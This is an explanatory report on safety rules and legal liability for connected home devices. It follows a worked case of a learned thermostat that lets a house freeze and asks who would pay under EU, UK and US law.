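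The federal government also created the US Cyber Trust Mark, a security label for connected consumer products. The label is voluntary, so even if it succeeds, companies can still sell insecure thermostats without it. The Federal Communications Commission adopted the programme in 2024 and chose the testing company UL Solutions to lead it, but UL Solutions withdrew in December 2025, before the label had reached shops.

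A few states go further. Since 2020, California has required connected devices to have reasonable security features. If people can log in to a device with a password from outside the home network, the device generally meets this requirement when each unit has its own password or the user must create a new one before first use. Oregon has a similar law. Only government lawyers can enforce California's law, so a family can't sue under it.

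Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 comes closest to a state rule on human control of critical infrastructure. It requires operators that let AI control such infrastructure to write a risk management policy. This duty is weaker than Article 14's, since a policy can describe how to manage an AI system without giving anyone a way to stop it. The duty also applies to infrastructure operators, not to household devices.

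South Australia requires remote control instead of limiting it. Since September 2020, new rooftop solar systems there have needed an agent who can disconnect them remotely when the grid is in danger. The rule is reasonable because too much solar power on a mild, sunny day can destabilise a grid. But it also means that every new system can be shut off remotely, so the agent's own security is important. Germany combined remote limits on heat pumps with a guaranteed minimum supply. If South Australia extended its rule to batteries, households that have them could need similar protection.

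### What the rules leave out

Even an ordinary thermostat is subject to safety rules in the EU. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 166* says that AI products outside the high-risk class must still be safe, and refers to the General Product Safety Regulation. Since December 2024, this regulation has required manufacturers to consider older people, cybersecurity and a product's ability to learn. It covers thermostat risks that more specific product laws do not. A regulator could use it to argue that a heating controller without a minimum temperature is unsafe for an 81-year-old.

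The argument would probably come too late to help her. The regulation sets no indoor temperature and doesn't require anyone outside the company to test a thermostat before sale. A regulator would first have to learn of the problem, and a doctor who treats a woman for hypothermia may have no reason to ask about her thermostat's software.

The law also leaves gaps for second-hand devices. The General Product Safety Regulation covers used goods that businesses sell, but not a camera that one neighbour sells to another. The new owner may still receive updates, since these normally go to the device rather than its first buyer. But the support period doesn't restart, and the previous owner's account may still have access. If the manufacturer has gone bankrupt, its duty to provide updates is of little use. A law requiring a factory reset that removes every old account and works without the manufacturer's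 servers would solve part of this problem.

The hardest gap to close is in the legal protection of residents who didn't buy the device. Under the EU's Data Act, the wife in the example house may have some rights to data from devices she owns, even though the accounts are in her husband's name. The mother owns none of the devices and has no contract with the manufacturer. European data protection law doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, so a relative who uses a camera inside the home may be exempt. Product safety law protects the mother from a dangerous device, whoever bought it, but gives her no right to a login, a warning or a working dial. Compensation depends on liability law, including the EU's Product Liability Directive.

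| Gap | Who is exposed | A rule that would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum temperature in learned heating control | Frail residents and young children | An independent floor that residents can raise |
| Support ends before the device wears out | Owners of old equipment | A clear end date, and safe offline operation afterwards |
| Old accounts survive a sale or separation | New owners and former partners | A local reset that removes all previous access |
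| Only the account holder has control | Tenants, relatives and carers | A wall control that remote commands can't immediately reverse |

### Would heavier rules help?

Manufacturers have a reasonable case against putting all of these devices in the high-risk class. A thermostat maker would have to write risk assessments and technical documentation, manage its data, keep logs and monitor the product after sale, even though thermostats rarely hurt anyone. The European Parliament and Council accepted part of this argument when they passed the Omnibus. They found that the AI Act had created a heavier compliance burden than expected, and that the old definition of a safety component could cover too many systems.

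The burden would fall hardest on small companies, which can't spread the cost over millions of sales. Some might remove learned control from their products, and households would lose its energy savings. Others might put off useful changes to avoid a new assessment. There is also little evidence that learned thermostats have made people ill, so a regulator can't show how many injuries the extra paperwork would prevent.

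The lack of evidence is a weaker argument than it seems, because the trials didn't measure illness and no recall system is designed to identify people whose homes were slightly too cold for weeks. Still, the manufacturers are probably right that high-risk status is the wrong remedy for most thermostats. It would require extensive documentation of the AI system, but the mother needs a house that stays above 16 °C and a dial that works.

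A short rule about what the device must do would protect her better, and it could apply equally to learned models, fixed schedules and commands from an electricity company. The British charger regulations show that lawmakers can write this kind of rule for a household product. The burden seems small, since a minimum temperature of 16 °C cost about 16 cents over a freezing night in the worked example.

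A rule setting a minimum temperature would still need exceptions. Someone who leaves a holiday cottage empty all winter has good reason to set the thermostat just above freezing, and a manufacturer can't easily tell that cottage from a house whose only occupant is asleep. The law could let an owner lower the minimum by pressing a button on the thermostat itself. The normal minimum would return as soon as anyone touched the controls. This would stop a former husband from lowering it from another city, but not a landlord who visits the flat with a key.

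## Who is liable when an automated home device causes harm?

A minimum-temperature rule would prevent some injuries, but a family whose house has already frozen needs compensation. In the EU, it is usually easiest to claim from the device's maker, because the family doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. British and American law also hold manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but how those rules apply to software is less settled. Claims against an electricity company, an installer or a relative usually require proof of carelessness or a broken contract.

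### One burst pipe, seven possible defendants

Suppose the heat pump stops at eight in the evening on the freezing weekend described earlier, when the couple in the example house are away and the mother is ill in bed. By eight the next morning the rooms are at 6.5 °C. A water pipe in an outside wall, which is colder than the rooms, has frozen and split. The mother gets up, slips on the flooded kitchen floor and breaks her hip. Her injury claim is worth $60,000, and repairs to the house cost $40,000.

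Nobody yet knows why the heating stopped. The occupancy model may have failed to detect her, or an update may have been faulty. The electricity company, an intruder or the husband may have sent a command that stopped it. The table shows whom she could sue.

| Possible defendant | What she would have to prove | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat maker | The thermostat was defective and caused her injury | It worked as designed, or something else stopped the heating |
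| Software or model developer | A defect in its software made the thermostat unsafe | The thermostat maker used the software badly |
| Cloud provider | Its service was a defective part of the product, or it was careless | The thermostat should heat the house without a server |
| Electricity company | It sent a careless command or one its contract did not allow | The customer agreed, and the thermostat should have had a minimum |
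| Installer | Careless work, such as putting the sensor in the wrong place | It followed the maker's instructions |
| Landlord, if the family rents | Failure to repair the heating, or careless use of remote access | Nobody reported a fault |
| Owner or account holder | Carelessness, such as ignoring a low-temperature alert | The app showed a normal temperature |

### When is a thermostat defective under EU law?

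The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Compensation covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to private property and loss of personal data. There is no minimum claim and no cap. The family can't use the directive to recover the price of the faulty thermostat, and they have no claim under it for a cold night that injures nobody and damages nothing.

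The directive treats software as a product however the company supplies it, so it covers a model in a data centre as well as the firmware in the thermostat. A digital service that a device needs for one of its functions counts as a component if the device's maker provides or authorises it. The directive's examples include a voice assistant that controls other products. A thermostat maker doesn't become responsible for an assistant just by making the two compatible, but the mother could still claim from the assistant's own provider. Internet providers are outside these rules, though a thermostat that becomes unsafe when the connection drops may itself be defective.

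A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a connected service under its control, and it keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. The manufacturer therefore can't use this defence for a bad update it sent three years after a family bought the thermostat, or for dangerous behaviour that the model learned in the customer's house.

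A maker can also be liable for failing to provide a security fix. The directive itself doesn't require updates, though the Cyber Resilience Act will. If the maker offered a fix and the owner didn't install it, the maker may avoid liability.

In the burst-pipe case, the maker could argue that no one expects a thermostat to notice a woman lying still. Courts judge a product by what the public at large expects, not by what one frail resident expects, although they also consider foreseeable use and the needs of the product's intended users. A warning in the manual doesn't make an unsafe product safe. The mother's simpler argument is that a heating controller should stop pipes from freezing even in an empty house. If so, the thermostat was defective whether or not the model should have detected her.

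### Evidence, presumptions and defences

The mother must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Once she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The maker may have to compile new documents from its records and present them in a form she can understand. The court must also presume some facts in her favour unless the maker disproves them.

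| What the court presumes | Condition | How it could arise here |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The maker fails to disclose evidence as required | It withholds its record of the night's commands |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The law requires a log and the thermostat keeps none |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The thermostat calls for 20 °C but never starts the heat pump |
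| The causal link | The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | A heating controller fails in a hard frost and a pipe bursts |
| A defect, the causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult, and what she alleges is likely | Nobody can reconstruct why the model classed the house as empty |

The last presumption suits thermostats that use machine learning, which the directive lists among the reasons proof may be too difficult. She doesn't have to explain how the model works, but she must still show that a defect in the thermostat is a likely cause. If a model error, a command from the electricity company and a command from her son-in-law's phone are equally probable causes, there is only a one-in-three chance that her claim against the maker is correct. The presumption about missing logs would rarely help, because the AI Act's logging rules cover only high-risk systems,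 and most thermostats aren't in that class.

A maker can still defend itself by proving that the defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement, or that nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of the time. The second defence, called the development risk defence, depends on the most advanced knowledge available, not on what the company knew. A thermostat maker would struggle to use it for an occupancy error, since researchers have published how often motion sensors miss people who keep still.

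User terms can't limit the maker's liability to an injured person, but there are time limits on claims. The injured person has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to compensation generally ends ten years after the maker first put the product on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A household whose controller lasts fifteen years would therefore lack this protection for the last five, unless someone had substantially modified the controller in the meantime.

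### Which products and which countries?

The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the start date by a day, so the directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The relevant date is when the maker or importer first supplied that product in the EU. A thermostat that reached a shop in November 2026 stays under the 1985 rules even if a family buys it in February 2027. A later software update could bring it under the new rules, but only if the update changed the thermostat enough to count as a substantial modification.

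The directive works through national laws, which all member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by August, and twelve other countries had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), from early November, lists only Hungary and Croatia as finished, although at least four countries were by then. Its forecast that many countries would be late still looks sound.

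If a country is late in writing the directive into national law, the mother generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. The court would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and she might be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

National laws will also differ in ways that could affect her. Finland doesn't plan to allow the development risk defence. Reed Smith also reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold for the presumption that applies when proof is difficult, which may conflict with the directive. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Germany's draft allowed compensation for pain and suffering under its general civil law.

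### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement on it.

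The withdrawal matters most in claims against defendants who use AI but did not make it. If the electricity company's software switched off the wrong houses, the mother could try to argue that the company's control service was a component of the thermostat. If that failed, she would have to claim in contract or negligence under national law, without the new directive's presumptions. A claim against a landlord who used an AI system to manage the heating would also have to be made this way.

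Product liability also doesn't cover privacy violations, discrimination or purely financial losses. A family whose battery controller sold electricity at a loss would have to rely on its contract, and one whose camera exposed private footage would need data protection law. The withdrawn proposal would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but it wouldn't have made anyone liable without fault. Its disclosure rule would seldom have applied in the example house, where few systems are high-risk.

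### The UK and its current reform

Great Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the old European rules. A thermostat is a product under the Act, and a claim about a defective one can probably include the software inside it. It is much less certain whether the Act covers software supplied separately, such as a cloud-based assistant. The Act has produced few reported judgments, and the Law Commission's *Product liability* notes that these suggest claimants have serious trouble proving defects and causation in complex cases.

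The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026. It provisionally proposes to:

- treat software and AI systems as products, however companies deliver them
- let courts presume a defect in some cases, and share the risk where evidence is exceptionally hard to get
- make online marketplaces and other companies in the supply chain potentially liable
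- restart the ten-year limit after a producer substantially modifies a product.

The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the commission expects to publish its final report late that year. Any change would then need legislation, so a family whose pipes burst this winter will have to rely on existing law.

Northern Ireland has to follow the EU directive under its post-Brexit trading arrangements, so identical thermostats could come under different rules in Belfast and Liverpool. Eversheds Sutherland found no significant progress on implementing the directive in Northern Ireland by September 2026.

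Other British claims depend on duties outside product law. In England, for instance, a landlord must keep a short-term tenant's heating installation in repair, a duty that usually arises once somebody has reported the fault. It is unclear how negligence law applies to AI, so the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, drafted a statement on the subject. The consultation on the draft closed in February 2026, according to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*.

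### Three kinds of claim in the US

Product liability in the US is mainly state law. Under strict liability, the mother would have to show that the thermostat was defective, but not that its maker was careless. A product can be defective because the individual unit differs from its design, because the design itself is unsafe, or because the warnings are inadequate. To prove that a design is unsafe, many states require evidence of a reasonable alternative, and she could point to the independent 16 °C thermostat described earlier.

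In a negligence claim, she would have to prove that a company failed to take reasonable care. Some American courts compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it could prevent, using a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if:

B < P · L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Keeping the example house at 16 °C cost about 16 cents on a freezing night, and the burst pipe caused a $100,000 loss. Ignoring the small cost of the parts, the precaution is worthwhile if the chance of such a loss is more than one in 625,000 a night. A jury wouldn't have to use the formula, but the mother has the stronger case under it.

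A warranty is a promise about the goods. Under the commercial code that nearly all states have adopted, a merchant promises that the goods it sells are fit for their ordinary purpose, unless it has validly excluded this promise. In many states the warranty also protects people in the buyer's household, so the mother could rely on it even though she didn't buy the thermostat.

American courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled that the contents of a mushroom guide were not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do its job might be one. Another appeals court decided in *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) that an algorithm for assessing criminal defendants was not a product under New Jersey law. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot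 app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court decided the question.

These disputes matter less for a thermostat, which is plainly a physical product with software in it, than for an assistant running on a company's servers.

### Arbitration clauses and home-device cases

Many companies' user terms require customers to take disputes to private arbitration and give up the right to join a class action. American courts generally enforce such clauses. The husband probably accepted one when he set up the thermostat. The mother didn't agree to the terms, so she has a good argument for going to court, although judges sometimes bind people who benefit from a contract they didn't sign.

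The best-known cases about home devices have not settled who pays for a physical injury. In *Darisse v. Nest Labs*, a buyer claimed that the Nest thermostat's own heat made it misread the room temperature. In 2016, a federal judge in California refused to let him sue on behalf of other buyers. Individual claims over a $250 thermostat are rarely worth a lawyer's time. In 2017, the security company ADT agreed to pay $16 million to settle class actions claiming that its unencrypted wireless alarms were easy to hack.

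In May 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Ring of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and of failing to protect accounts from hackers. The FTC said intruders got into about 55,000 American customers' accounts. Ring disputed the allegations but agreed to pay $5.8 million, set up a privacy and security programme, and delete certain videos along with any models it had developed from them.

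An arbitration clause doesn't bind a government agency that never agreed to it, so the FTC's case against Ring is important for customers who can't easily sue. But in 2024 the FTC sent about $5.6 million to some 117,000 customers, an average of only $48 each. That may be fair compensation for weak security, but it wouldn't cover treatment for a broken hip. The case also did not decide what Ring would owe someone injured after an intrusion.

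The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. A narrower California law, AB 316, has been in force since January 2026. It prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The mother would still have to prove the rest of her case.

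### Who holds the evidence, and who else is to blame?

To explain the shutdown, an engineer would need the logs from that evening and the version of the model that was running, because a learned model may have changed since then. The reinforcement learning controller in the Indiana trial updated itself every day, so it could behave differently in a test a month after an accident.

The records may also be spread among the thermostat maker, a cloud provider and the electricity company. Under Germany's new law, a court can order companies outside the lawsuit to disclose evidence, A&O Shearman reports. An outside company can refuse to reveal its own trade secrets, and its failure to disclose evidence doesn't create a presumption against the maker. Wherever they live, the family should keep the broken pipe, avoid resetting the thermostat and ask every company in writing to preserve its records.

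If a criminal used a security flaw to shut down the heating, EU law still requires the maker of a defective product to compensate the mother in full, though the maker can then try to recover the money from the criminal. American companies can argue that the crime broke the chain of causation, but that argument is weaker if they should have foreseen the crime. The case is more difficult if a former husband used a valid login, because the thermostat may not have been defective. The mother could sue him, but liability insurance usually excludes deliberate harm.

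Relatives may share the blame too. Suppose the thermostat sent a low-temperature alert, the husband dismissed it, and a court finds him 30% responsible for the mother's $60,000 loss. Under the EU directive, she can recover the full amount from the maker, which may then seek a contribution from him under national law. In an American state where each party pays only its own share, the maker would owe her $42,000, and she would have to seek the other $18,000 from her son-in-law.

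The directive allows a court to reduce compensation for the injured person's fault. If the wife had also dismissed the alert, she could receive less for the damaged house, but her mother's compensation for injury would not be reduced. Turning a dial the wrong way is weaker evidence of fault if the display was misleading or the maker should have expected the mistake.

### What home insurance pays for

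The family's home insurer would probably handle the flood claim long before a court decided who caused the damage. Standard American policies cover damage from frozen pipes only if the household drained the pipes or took reasonable care to keep the building heated. Relying on a thermostat set to 20 °C should usually count as reasonable care, but an insurer might dispute this if the husband ignored an alert.

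After paying for the repairs, the insurer can usually take over the family's claim against the maker, which is called subrogation. The EU directive expressly allows this. An insurer has engineers and lawyers, and it may notice that the same thermostat appears in dozens of burst-pipe claims. However, the insurer generally acquires only the rights its customer had, so in the US the husband's arbitration agreement may bind it too.

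The insurer may have no interest in the case beyond the $40,000 it paid out on the house. The mother's injury is a separate claim, and the liability cover in standard American home policies excludes injuries to relatives who live in the household. A visiting neighbour who slipped on the same floor could therefore have a better chance of an insurance payment than the mother.

### Who should pay?

Strict liability for the maker gives an injured resident one obvious company to claim from. The maker chose the design, can correct it in every home and can spread the cost over all its customers. The main objection is that the maker may have to pay for other people's decisions and pass the cost on in higher prices. At a parliamentary hearing on Germany's product liability bill, a representative of the chambers of industry and commerce warned of more expensive products, according to the Deutscher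 Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). The requirement to prove a defect limits the maker's liability for other people's decisions. Without it, a maker could have to pay because a landlord deliberately turned off the heating.

Another proposal is to divide liability according to how much control each party had. If the maker had 60% of the control, the electricity company 30% and the husband 10%, they would owe the mother $36,000, $18,000 and $6,000. This gives everyone who can prevent an accident a reason to do so. But control is hard to measure, and she would have to pursue three parties for one injury. If the electricity company went bankrupt, she would lose $18,000. Letting her collect everything from any liable company and leaving the companies to divide the bill afterwards is fairer, and is how the EU directive treats companies liable for the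 same damage.

The best reason for compulsory insurance is that people can't collect compensation from a company with no money. Suppose one thermostat in 100,000 causes a $100,000 loss each year. The expected cost is only $1 per thermostat a year, before the insurer's expenses. A maker with a million thermostats in use would expect ten such claims a year and could plan for them, while a maker with 5,000 would expect one every twenty years and might be bankrupted by it.

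The rate in this example is invented. The lack of a real one is a serious objection, because insurers can't price a risk well without records of past claims, and they might charge small firms too much or refuse to cover them. Germany's parliament has asked the government to study compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers, as well as a privately financed compensation fund. Starting with foreign manufacturers makes sense, because a family may have little chance of collecting money from a company on another continent.

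Compulsory logging would help with every type of claim, and would also protect a maker whose thermostat had only carried out the electricity company's command. The logs would need little storage, since one 200-byte entry every 15 minutes comes to about 1.7 megabytes over 90 days. Privacy is a more serious concern, but storing entries locally and deleting them early would reduce it, as long as the device kept its entries once a resident reported an accident. In the EU, a logging rule would also strengthen the mother's claim if the thermostat kept no log, because the court could then presume that the thermostat was defective.
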